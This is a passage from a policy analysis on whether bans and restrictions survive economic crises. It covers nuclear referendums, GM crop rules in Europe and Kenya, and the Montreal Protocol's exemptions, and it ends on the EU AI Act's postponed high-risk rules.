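| Switzerland, 1990 | None; the moratorium lapsed in 2000 | 10 | They refused to restore it in 2003 |
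| Italy, 2011 | Enabling law of 2026 | 15 | They could force a vote, but need high turnout |
| Switzerland, 2017 | Law passed in June 2026 | 9 | They decide in February 2027 |

Seven votes are too few to estimate a rate, but a popular vote seems to have protected most of these bans for one to four decades. That is less than the century-long effect Freitas-Groff found for close votes on state policies, and nuclear power may differ because newspapers and politicians keep returning to it. A large majority does not seem to make the result last longer, since Italy's 2011 vote, with 94% against nuclear power, has held for a third as long as Austria's, with 50.5% against.

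How well a popular vote protects a ban depends more on the rules for overturning it than on the size of the original vote. In Sweden and Montana, a bare majority of legislators could reverse the voters' decision, while Austria's parties required a two-thirds majority. Swiss supporters of the ban can force a referendum by collecting signatures and need only a simple majority to win it, so they have a real chance of stopping parliament from lifting the ban. A turnout rule helps whichever side benefits when people stay at home. In Taiwan it kept a closed plant shut in August 2025, while in Italy it now favours the return of nuclear power. A popular vote usually delays the end of a ban, and whether the ban lasts until another vote depends on who can demand one.

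If the Swiss vote Yes, their ban will have lasted nine years. The war will be only part of the reason it ended, since the government proposed lifting it in 2024. The size of the majority would help to measure the war's effect. A Yes vote of about 53% would match the poll from before the war, while 60% or more would suggest that high prices and insecure supplies had persuaded more voters.

A No vote would be better evidence that voters can protect a restriction in a crisis, because they would be keeping it against the wishes of the government, both houses of parliament and most of business. But it might reflect concern about money more than fear of accidents, since opponents have focused much of their effort on money. A No might also lead to a second vote. Swiss law lets the organisers of an initiative withdraw it on condition that the government's alternative survives a referendum. If the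 blackout committee has done that and the alternative fails, the committee's own proposal goes to the voters next. That proposal would change the constitution, so it would need a majority of the cantons as well as of the people.

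## Rules on genetically modified crops: does public distrust outlast hunger and high prices?

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030, whereas the country's 1990 nuclear moratorium lapsed after ten years. The crop moratorium has stayed in force through the food price spike of 2007 and 2008, the recession that followed and the record food prices of 2022.

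A GM crop carries DNA that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory. Most commercial varieties tolerate a weedkiller, produce a protein that kills insects, or both. Governments usually have separate rules for growing GM crops, importing them, and selling them as food or feed. Many countries forbid their farmers to grow GM crops but import them to feed livestock. A ban on growing them may survive high prices because it does little to limit supply, so a country's refusal to import GM food during a famine is a better test of how much hardship voters will bear.

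### Europe's halt on approvals

The first shiploads of GM soybeans reached Europe from the United States in 1996. That year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. Shoppers had little reason to trust officials who said GM food was harmless, and supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients from their own brands.

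In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new GM approvals until the European Union (EU) had rules on labelling and tracing. This halt never became law. After approving a GM crop in 1998, the EU did not approve another until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a type of sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the European Union's halt on approving genetically modified crops. In 2006 the WTO panel found that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that six EU countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The halt had ended in 2004, but most of the national bans on growing the crops stayed in place after the ruling.

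The halt ended because the governments behind it got the rules they had asked for. Since April 2004, food has needed a GM label if any ingredient is more than 0.9% GM material. Few companies wanted to sell food with that label, so European shops stocked almost none of it, even though it was legal.

World maize prices more than doubled between 2006 and the middle of 2008, and rice prices nearly tripled in a few months. European governments still tightened their rules on growing GM crops. In February 2008, France banned an insect-resistant maize, the only GM crop then grown on European farms. In March 2009, 22 of the 27 EU governments refused to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans. Germany banned the maize the next month, during a deep recession.

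Until 2015, an EU government that wanted to ban the growing of GM crops had to claim new evidence of risk. A change in EU law that year let governments cite other reasons, such as farm policy or land use, and within months 17 countries and four regions had opted out of growing GM crops. The European Commission then proposed a similar right to refuse imports of GM food and feed. The European Parliament rejected the proposal by 577 votes to 75, partly because farmers depended on imported feed.

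### Why the growing ban costs Europe so little

The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soymeal a year, mostly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where almost all soy is GM. Most of it is fed to livestock. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label, so shoppers who avoid GM food buy these products without knowing how the animals were fed.

Some invented figures show how much more a ban on GM feed could cost Europe than a ban on growing GM maize. Suppose that insect-resistant maize would give European farmers an extra million tonnes a year. At 200 euros a tonne, the ban on growing it costs them 200 million euros a year, or 400 million if maize prices double. If the EU also banned GM feed, and non-GM soy cost 100 euros a tonne more than GM soy, replacing 30 million tonnes would cost 3 billion euros a year, or 6 billion if a shortage doubled the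 premium. That much non-GM soy might not be available at all.

When the import rules began to disrupt feed imports, the EU relaxed them. In 2009 European ports turned away American soy that contained traces of GM maize the EU had not yet approved. Feed companies warned of shortages, and in 2011 the EU began to tolerate up to 0.1% of such material in feed but kept zero tolerance for food.

EU voting rules also let governments vote against GM imports such as soy and still expect to receive them. National governments rarely reach the large majority needed to approve or reject a new import, so the decision passes to the European Commission, which normally approves it.

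Switzerland gives up even less with its moratorium on GM crops. A national research programme reported in 2012 that GM crops posed no particular danger to health or the environment, and that Swiss farmers would gain little from them. Parliament extended the moratorium a few months later. Supporters had asked for a pause partly to allow time for research, so its renewal after reassuring results suggests that safety was no longer the main reason, if it ever had been. Swiss farmers sell expensive food to customers who value its natural image, and their main union backs the moratorium. GM feed is legal with approval, but importers have brought in almost none since 2008. No comparable group of businesses profited from the nuclear moratorium, and power companies were eager for it to end.

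### Southern Africa's famine

In 2002, drought and bad policy left about 14 million people in six southern African countries short of food. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food aid agency, brought in American maize, some of it genetically modified (GM). Farmers in the region often plant part of the grain they receive, so they could have ended up growing GM maize.

Swaziland accepted the GM maize as whole grain, but Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe asked for it to be milled first. Flour can't germinate, so milling kept GM plants out of their fields while still letting people eat. This worked as an exemption, much like those for essential uses in the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals.

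Zambia refused genetically modified maize, even as flour, though more than two million of its people needed food. President Levy Mwanawasa said that hunger was no reason to give people poison. He sent scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States, and confirmed the refusal in October 2002 after they advised caution. The WFP had to remove maize already in the country, and hungry villagers raided at least one store before the WFP could empty it.

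Concern about export markets explains only part of Zambia's refusal. Zambian farmers sold baby corn and other vegetables to Europe, and feared losing those customers if GM maize spread. But milling the maize would have prevented it from spreading, since flour can't be planted. Zambia must have had another reason to refuse flour, such as fear for people's health or suspicion of American motives.

The refusal also did less harm than expected. The WFP and other donors found non-GM grain elsewhere, the 2003 harvest was good, and the mass starvation that many had predicted did not happen. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people went hungrier or died because food came late. The harm fell on villagers rather than on the president and advisers who made the decision.

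The milling exemption has lasted. *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) lists Zimbabwe among the African countries that ban both growing and importing GM crops. But when drought left Zimbabwe short of maize in 2020, it let in GM grain as long as mills ground it under supervision.

### Kenya lifts its ban

Kenya's cabinet banned GM crops on 8 November 2012, weeks after a French study reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal retracted the study a year later. Kenya already had a 2009 biosafety law and an authority to assess each crop, but the cabinet prohibited imports and open cultivation until a review settled whether GM crops harmed health. According to the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025), a task force submitted its report in 2014, but the government never published it. The ban stayed in force for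 eight years after the task force reported.

Kenya's cabinet lifted the ban on 3 October 2022, during the region's worst drought in about forty years. William Ruto had become president less than three weeks before, so it is again hard to tell whether hardship or the change of government led to the decision. Ruto had been deputy president for most of the time the ban was in force, which makes the drought look more important, though he hadn't been in charge then.

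The first lawsuit came ten days later. On 15 December the High Court froze the cabinet's decision until it could hear experts on health and the environment. The government appealed and lost, because the judges weren't convinced that Kenyans would suffer if the freeze continued, according to The Standard's *Double loss for State as court affirms GMO ban*. Kenya was in a food crisis, but it could still buy maize that wasn't GM.

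In October 2023 another court, an environmental one, found Kenya's biosafety rules adequate. Thirteen months later the High Court ruled that this judgment had settled the matter and dismissed the remaining petitions, which ended the freeze. Feed and seed companies took steps to import GM products, according to OFI Magazine. On 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal imposed a new injunction.

The appeal judges had to decide only whether the Kenya Peasants League had an arguable appeal, whether a later victory would be worthless without an injunction, and where the public interest lay. They did not decide that GM food was dangerous. On the second question, they noted that the government's side did not dispute that GM crops are hard to remove once farmers have adopted them, since the plants reproduce and cross with other varieties. The judges ordered a quick hearing and thought a wait of "a couple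 of months" would be worthwhile.

Opponents of GM maize had lost the political argument in 2022, and imports would have begun if nobody had acted. Because of the injunction, the government now has to win in court before any imports can begin. A claim of irreversible harm is especially useful for getting this kind of order because it supports a pause before anyone has proved the harm. The order still allowed research and the sale of GM varieties that were already approved (The Star, 2025).

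### The drought of 2026

Kenya's ban now faces a harder test than in 2022. Rainfall in June and July 2026 was among the lowest since 1980 across much of the grain belt. In *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Gitonga and Kimitei (2026) cut their forecast for the maize crop from 4.5 million tonnes to 2.2 million. They expect Kenya to need record imports of 2.3 million tonnes.

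Sihlobo (2026), in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, urges Kenya to import South Africa's maize surplus, which he puts at more than 3 million tonnes. Around 80% of South Africa's maize crop is GM, according to Freight News' *Lifting ban on GM maize imports prudent for Kenya*. Sihlobo is South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture and the chief economist of its farm business association, so he represents the sellers. He is right, however, that Kenya can't simply buy from the world market instead, because Kenyans eat white maize and the biggest exporters mainly grow yellow maize for animals.

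Whether Kenya can manage without South African maize depends on three nearby countries that grow non-GM white maize. Gitonga and Kimitei forecast exports of 0.7 million tonnes from Tanzania, 0.6 million from Zambia and 0.3 million from Uganda. If Kenya bought all of this, it would still be 0.7 million tonnes short, which is nearly two months of consumption. But Zambia had a record harvest, and its own estimates suggest it could spare about 1.47 million tonnes. If it sold all of that to Kenya, the three countries could just cover the gap. However, they have other customers, and Zambia may hold grain back because it expects a poor harvest next year.

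Zambia could therefore profit from the kind of distrust that led it to refuse food aid in 2002. As long as Kenya bars GM maize, Zambia faces less competition from South Africa in selling Kenya any non-GM surplus it has. Zambian farmers thus have a reason to want both countries' restrictions to continue. This is a better example than the baby corn of an export market helping to keep a ban in place.

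By late November Ruto was seeking import deals with three countries in the region, according to Africa Intelligence's *Ruto turns to neighbours for maize to stave off shortages* (2026), which warned of a possible shortfall as early as February 2027. Kenya holds a general election in August. The government has also waived the usual 50% import duty on non-GM yellow maize so that feed mills would leave white maize for people, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya's maize imports jump 51% after duty-free yellow maize policy*.

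None of this affects the ban, and enforcement has, if anything, become stricter. allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026) reports that in July the National Biosafety Authority told customs and plant health officers to make sure every GM import had clearance. Kenya could copy its southern neighbours and admit GM grain for immediate milling, but the injunction covers food as well as crops, so the government would probably have to persuade the judges first.

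### Changing what counts as modified

Gene editing gave opponents of GM restrictions a way to avoid public distrust. Older methods of genetic modification usually insert a gene from another species. Editing tools such as CRISPR can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, and may produce a mutation that ordinary breeding could have produced. A government can then say that the plant isn't really GM.

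The EU's GM law dates from 2001, before the newer methods of mutating crops existed. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law covered crops made with these methods. If it had ruled the other way, the law would have gradually weakened without being amended, as breeders adopted the new methods. After the ruling, anyone who wanted looser rules had to openly change the law's definition of a GM crop.

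England did so first. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023 created a class of "precision bred" organisms, whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding or natural processes, and took them out of the GM rules. Other genetically modified organisms stayed under the old rules. The new system took effect for plants in November 2025. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that companies may sell precision-bred products in Scotland and Wales but may not grow them there. This puts Scottish and Welsh farmers in roughly the same position as most European farmers with GM soy. In Northern Ireland, which follows many EU rules, companies may neither grow nor sell precision-bred products.

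The EU adopted a similar law on 17 June 2026. It covers plants made with "new genomic techniques", meaning targeted mutation and the transfer of genes between plants that could cross naturally. It divides them into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Limited changes that conventional breeding could have produced | All other plants made with the new techniques |
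| Before sale | Officials check that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Label | On seed bags only | On food as well as seed |
| National bans on growing | No opt-out | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A plant can't enter category 1 if its new trait is tolerance of a weedkiller or production of a known insecticide, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). According to the European Commission, the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and gene-edited crops remain under the GM rules until then. Farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route out of the GM rules (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). England's act covers animals, but the regulations so far deal only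 with plants.

Kenya has taken the same step without a new law. In May 2026 its biosafety authority decided that bananas edited to resist a bacterial disease were not GM because they contained no foreign genetic material, according to CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026). The injunction presumably doesn't apply to them. Kenyan scientists can now prepare field trials, but the courts still keep out GM maize that South Africans have eaten for two decades.

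Redefining what a ban covers is easier than repealing it because politicians don't have to tell voters they were wrong. The ban stays, and people who dislike GM food don't have to change their minds. Opponents of the change have to explain why a technical category matters, which is harder than defending a ban that everyone recognises.

Critics' best argument in Europe is about the loss of labels. Testbiotech's *Majority of EU Member States in favour of deregulation of NGT plants* (2025), from a German group critical of genetic engineering, objects that the new rules remove food labels, tracing and risk assessment for almost all plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). Labels kept GM food out of European shops after 2004, when selling it was legal again. Without them, shoppers who distrust gene-edited food will have no easy way to avoid it except by buying organic, so the reform may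 succeed without changing public opinion.

### Was it hunger or the new technique?

The dates suggest that the new technique, more than the food crisis, prompted the change in rules. After the court ruling of 2018, EU governments asked for a study in 2019. The Commission published it in April 2021 and in September announced its plan for a law, five months before Russia invaded Ukraine and food prices reached a record. In England, Boris Johnson had promised to free British science from GM rules in his first speech as prime minister, in July 2019. Food security became a more prominent argument later. ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) lists it among the aims of the EU law, along with less dependence on imports.

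The content of the EU law also suggests that high prices were not the main reason for it. The obvious way to relieve a food crisis would have been to let farmers plant the weedkiller-tolerant and insect-resistant crops that Americans have grown for thirty years. But the law keeps both traits out of the easier category, leaves the older GM rules almost unchanged, and makes farmers wait until 2028.

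Hardship may still have helped to pass the law, since the vote in April 2026 was so close that worries about food supply could have decided it. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, which has the same effect as voting No. The 18 governments in favour represented 66.59% of the EU's population, according to Inf'OGM, and they needed 65%. The law would have failed if one supporter the size of Portugal had changed sides. The Gulf war probably didn't decide the vote, because a majority of governments had already backed the deal in a trial vote in December 2025, ten weeks before the war began.

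Hunger and high prices on their own have done less to loosen restrictions. They led to the milling exemptions in southern Africa, and pressure on feed prices helped to produce the EU's tolerance for traces. Among these cases, only in Kenya in 2022 does a food crisis seem to have ended a ban on growing GM crops, and a court suspended that decision before the end of the year. Governments in southern Africa and the EU made it easier to import food or feed but not to grow GM crops, which makes sense because imported grain can relieve a shortage sooner than a newly planted crop.

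Falling distrust is another possible explanation for the reforms. In a 2010 survey for the EU, about two thirds of Europeans said they worried about GM ingredients in food. In 2019, only 27% picked them from a list as one of their main food worries. The questions were too different to measure the change, but concern has probably faded. This might explain why opponents couldn't stop the new law, but it can't alone explain why the EU relaxed its rules for edited crops and not for older GM ones, unless people distrust editing less.

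Public distrust explains why these bans exist better than it explains why they last. In nearly every case, people who refused GM crops had another source of food or animal feed. Europe imported soy for its animals, Zambia received non-GM food aid, and Kenya imported maize from Tanzania and Uganda. Courts also helped protect Kenya's ban, and farmers who profit from a GM-free label helped protect Switzerland's. The substitutes have never completely run out so far, so the evidence can't show what voters would do without them.

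Kenya may soon test whether distrust of GM crops outlasts a food shortage. If its neighbours can't supply enough white maize by February, the country will have to choose between importing South African grain and leaving its mills short, six months before an election. The Court of Appeal judges said in 2025 that their order had to take account of food insecurity as well as the risks of GM crops. That was after a fairly good harvest, and the government could now return to court with a much stronger claim that Kenyans would suffer if the order stayed in place.

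## Design features that the resilient restrictions shared

Kenya's cabinet could lift its ban on GM maize without consulting any other country, and most of the governments described so far had the same freedom. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, is a treaty that governments agreed in 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The treaty's limits kept tightening through the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, so it is a useful comparison with the national restrictions.

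### The Montreal Protocol

The chemicals include CFCs, which manufacturers used in fridges, aerosol cans and foam, and methyl bromide, a gas that farmers injected into soil to kill pests. Each country's limit starts from its past production and consumption and falls in steps. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and methyl bromide by 2005, while poorer countries had until 2010 and 2015, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–20 November 2008* (2008). Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by an "adjustment", which takes effect without ratification, but adding a new chemical requires a ratified amendment. This resembles the mix of fixed and flexible parts that Jordan and Moore found in durable European climate policies.

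Members may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that refused to join would have lost most of its suppliers and customers, and a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory there and exporting back to members. As more countries joined, those that stayed out lost more trade. Companies can avoid a purely national ban by moving production to a country without one.

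Since 1990 rich countries have also paid into a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's limits stay in force by default, but donors have to refill the fund every three years, so the fund is the part of the treaty most exposed to a crisis. The members met in Doha in November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed. Experts had estimated that the fund would need between $399 million and $630 million for the next three years. The members settled on $490 million, including $400 million of new money, the same amount of new money as in the previous three years. Some donors had come with permission to pay more, but others said that the financial crisis made an increase unrealistic. Nobody reopened the phase-out deadlines, including the earlier deadline that members had set the previous year for HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes that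 also damage ozone. The Doha meeting also marked the closing of the last CFC factories in India and China.

Funding fell short again in November 2026, when the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of that is new, the Ozone Secretariat reports, and the rest is carried over from earlier rounds. The expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the oil shock has affected the cuts themselves. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that production and use of HFCs, the newer coolants that the treaty now also limits, peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, but that was before the war.

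### Exemptions in the recession

After a deadline passes, a country can still ask to make or import a chemical for an "essential" use. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, the use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. There must also be no feasible alternative and not enough of the chemical in existing stocks. For most chemicals, the government must apply at least nine months before the members' annual meeting. An expert panel reviews the request and publishes its advice three months before the meeting, where the members decide. The panel must also identify previously approved uses that no longer qualify.

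Most of these exemptions went to asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the drug. In 1998 the world's manufacturers were using about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998). The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* shows the CFC total falling from 13,870 tonnes in 1996 to 1,928 in 2007 and 682 in 2009. The total rose to 2,488 tonnes in 2010, but that was the year poorer countries reached their own CFC deadline and first needed exemptions, so the rise was not necessarily a concession to hard times. The total fell again the next year, and there were no CFC exemptions after 2015.

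The exemption test for methyl bromide is looser, which should have made the ban easier to weaken in a recession. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* defines a use as "critical" if losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible alternative. It is easier for a struggling strawberry grower to make that case than to argue that strawberries are essential to society.

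Yet the exemptions kept shrinking. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) lists the amounts approved for rich countries: 16,050 tonnes for 2005, 6,990 for 2008, 5,255 for 2009, 3,867 for 2010 and 2,343 for 2011. Members set the 2009 amount in September 2007, before the crisis, so the amounts for 2010 and 2011, which they set in November 2008 and November 2009, are the better test. Those amounts fell by 26% and 39%, at least as steeply as in 2008 and 2009, when they fell by about a quarter each year.

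The recession was still a mild test of the treaty, because it did not make coolants or fumigants scarce. The panel also warns that some growers were using up old stocks, so approved amounts may have fallen faster than actual use.

### When an exemption protects a ban

In 2004 the critical-use exemption looked likely to defeat the ban on methyl bromide. The United States asked to keep 39% of its 1991 level for 2005, the first year the limit was supposed to be zero, and 12 other industrialised countries also wanted exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The European Union objected, and the members had to hold a special meeting, where they agreed to cap new production at 30% of the 1991 level and make users draw on stockpiles for the rest. American companies held about 13,000 tonnes in 2004, more than the 9,553 tonnes approved for the whole country for 2005. American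 officials once classed golf courses, turf and tobacco as critical uses, according to EPA's *List of Critical Uses*. NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* reports that growers in Europe and Australia gave up the chemical much faster.

But the American share fell every year, from 37% of the 1991 level in 2005 to 2.2% in 2013, and the United States stopped applying a few years later. The only request for 2025 came from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. In 2026 no country applied. The exemption lapsed unless a government applied again and showed that the alternatives still did not work. This put the burden on the ban's opponents, whereas an American funding rider puts it on the ban's supporters.

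The treaty has another, quite different exemption for methyl bromide, which covers "quarantine and pre-shipment" uses. Exporters and port officials fumigate timber, fruit and other goods to stop pests from crossing borders, and countries leave these uses out of their totals under the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The exemption has no cap or end date and requires no application. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, more than rich countries received for all critical uses in 2008. The amount of methyl bromide in the air has hardly fallen since 2019.

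Part of that use is hard to avoid, because importing countries require fumigation. But the panel considers several alternatives at least as effective for pre-shipment treatment, and New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly by switching to another gas and capturing fumes, and partly by having some timber treated on arrival in India instead. Governments also decide what counts as quarantine. Only the United States includes the treatment of nursery soil, which used up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009, over a third as much as the country's critical-use allowance that year. The Canadian nursery had to apply each year to use a few tonnes for much the same purpose.

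An exemption therefore seems to protect a ban when it has a cap, expires by default, and lets someone other than the user decide who qualifies. In a crisis, it lets a government help the people a ban hurts most without reopening the ban. For example, several countries depended on methyl bromide for one application that had no substitute. According to C2ES (2016), the members agreed to put off any compliance case until two years after the expert panel had found a substitute. An exemption undermines a ban when users or their governments can decide that they qualify and their use doesn't count towards a limit.

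### Fifteen restrictions side by side

The table describes each restriction as it stood when the crisis began. "Hard to undo" means that repeal would have required years of rebuilding. A substitute counts only if it was still available at an affordable price during the crisis. "Beneficiaries" are organised groups whose income or business plans depended on the restriction.

| Restriction | Legal form | Pressure | Outcome | No renewal needed | Hard to undo | Substitute | Exemptions | Beneficiaries | Visible local harm | Support across parties | Treaty |
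|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Prohibition | Constitutional amendment | Depression | Repealed | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Austria's reactor ban | Statute, later constitutional | Oil shock, 1979 | Kept | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| US lead limits | Regulation | Recession, 1982 | Kept, then tightened | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| US drilling riders | Funding rider | Oil price, 2008 | Lapsed | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
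| Eastern Gulf drilling ban | Statute with end date | Oil price, 2008 | Kept | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Montreal Protocol | Treaty | Recession, 2008 | Kept with exemptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Swiss GM moratorium | Renewable moratorium | Food prices, 2008 and 2022 | Kept | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Groningen gas limit | Yearly ministerial decision | Gas price, 2022 | Kept | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
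| England's fracking moratorium | Ministerial policy | Gas price, 2022 | Lifted, restored | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| German reactor closures | Phase-out law | Gas price, 2022 | Delayed, completed | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Belgian reactor closures | Phase-out law | Gas price, 2022 | Weakened, repealed | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Kenya's GM ban | Cabinet decision | Drought, 2022 | Lifted, restored by a court | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
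| Italy's halt on reactors | Referendums | Gas price, 2022 | Weakened | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| New Zealand's exploration ban | Statute | Gas shortage, 2024 | Repealed | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Taiwan's reactor closures | Phase-out law | Gas supply, 2026 | Weakened | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

If England, Germany and Kenya count as successes, nine of these restrictions held and six gave way.

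Restrictions are safer when they need no renewal. The clearest example is from 2008, when the American drilling riders were not renewed and lapsed, while the statute covering the eastern Gulf needed no renewal and stayed in force. Yet the Swiss GM moratorium has needed five extensions and received all of them. Renewal is probably riskiest when one opponent can block it, as President Bush could by threatening a veto.

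Physical steps that are hard to undo help explain why Germany's reactor closures held in 2026. Such steps did not stop Italy, which closed its last reactors in 1990, from moving to allow new ones.

All five restrictions survived where a substitute was available. Kenya is the most direct example of how a substitute can help, because the judges who kept the ban in place during the country's food crisis weren't convinced that Kenyans would suffer from it. But a substitute doesn't guarantee that a restriction will last. Wisconsin repealed its limits on new reactors even though gas was a cheap alternative.

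The methyl bromide ban gave exemptions to the growers who would otherwise have fought it hardest. Prohibition also had exemptions, which let doctors prescribe whisky and churches serve wine, but they did not help the millions of people who wanted a beer, and Prohibition was repealed.

Support from businesses that benefited from a restriction helped the lead limits most. Large refiners defended those limits because they would have lost sales to smaller competitors if the limits had been loosened. Hotels and fishing fleets benefited from the riders that had blocked offshore drilling, but they could not get them restored in 2009, even by a friendly Congress. The threat to them was less immediate, since a lease off Virginia would not have affected any hotel for years.

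Groningen is the strongest evidence that visible local harm helps a restriction last, since the limit on gas extraction held at record gas prices despite weak legal protection. The American pause on deepwater drilling is a counterexample. The government lifted it seven weeks early in October 2010, less than six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

Cross-party support has the best record of the features in the table, and Austria is the clearest example. But this feature is nearly the same thing as the outcome, because a restriction that every large party wants to keep is very unlikely to fall. Cross-party support can also fade. Both American parties voted for the Prohibition amendment in 1917, and fifteen years later the Democrats campaigned against it.

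The Montreal Protocol is the only case with treaty backing, and countries can leave a treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They acted out of fear of invasion, though, and a recession might not have had the same effect.

### How much depends on Germany

A simple score for each feature is the percentage of restrictions with it that held, minus the percentage of those without it that held. Having a substitute scores 60 percentage points, because all five restrictions with a substitute held, compared with four of the ten without one.

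Germany's place in the table is open to dispute. Its government let three reactors run past their legal deadline because of the gas crisis, which one could reasonably call giving way. One could also judge Germany by the 2026 crisis. By then the reactors were hard to restore, and the Christian Democrats, who had voted for the exit in 2011, regretted it.

| Feature | Germany held in 2022 | Germany gave way in 2022 | Germany judged in 2026 |
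|---|---|---|---|
| Support across parties | 75 | 61 | 67 |
| Substitute at hand | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Visible local harm | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| Treaty backing | 43 | 50 | 43 |
| Organised beneficiaries | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| Exemptions | 21 | 34 | 21 |
| No renewal needed | −8 | −17 | −8 |
| Steps hard to undo | −12 | −4 | 8 |

The ranking of features depends on how one disputed case, Germany, is classified, although the same four features stay in the top half throughout. If Germany is counted as having given way in 2022, having a substitute replaces cross-party support in first place, and exemptions move above beneficiaries. If 2026 is used as the test instead, steps that are hard to undo rise from last place to seventh, and their score becomes positive.

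The negative scores for needing no renewal are almost certainly misleading, because only three restrictions in the table needed renewal, and two of them, Groningen and the Swiss moratorium, had other protections. Directly comparing two American drilling bans in the same month gives better evidence.

### Limits of the comparison

With so few cases, a feature can match the outcomes by luck. If nine of the fifteen restrictions had held at random, any three chosen in advance would all have held 18% of the time, so the fact that all three restrictions with visible local harm held proves little. For a feature shared by five restrictions, such as having a substitute, the chance that all five would hold is 4%. But with eight features to try, one such match would not be very surprising.

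The features also occur together. The Montreal Protocol has seven of the eight, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered. Four of the five restrictions with a substitute also had organised beneficiaries, perhaps because the companies that sell a substitute want to keep the restriction. Separating their effects would require cases that have one without the other, and Austria is the only case here with a substitute and no organised beneficiaries.

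The table is also biased toward well-known cases, since journalists and researchers had already written about all of these restrictions. Anyone filling it in already knows how most of the cases ended, and may notice cross-party support more readily where a ban survived. Several outcomes, including those in Belgium, Taiwan and Kenya, could still change.

A fairer test would code the features before the outcome is known. The February 2027 vote on Switzerland's ban on new reactors allows such a test. The ban needs no renewal, but it has no treaty behind it and no agreement across parties, and nuclear power has no easy substitute in winter. The bans in Italy and Taiwan had a similar profile, so the table predicts that the Swiss ban will fall. If Swiss voters keep it, the most likely reason is their power to force a referendum, which the table leaves out.

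## How limits on AI have fared under economic pressure so far

Limits on AI are too new to have been through a recession. The broadest of them, the European Union's AI Act, dates from 2024. Pressure to loosen them has come mostly from fear of falling behind competitors. Expensive electricity, by contrast, has led American states and counties to restrict the data centres that AI runs on.

### Europe postpones its heaviest duties

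The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, applied from February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The most demanding rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They require risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including software used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers.

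The law that postponed the high-risk rules came into force six days before that deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The EU also permanently narrowed some duties. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which will get its own requirements. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to support them in learning about it.

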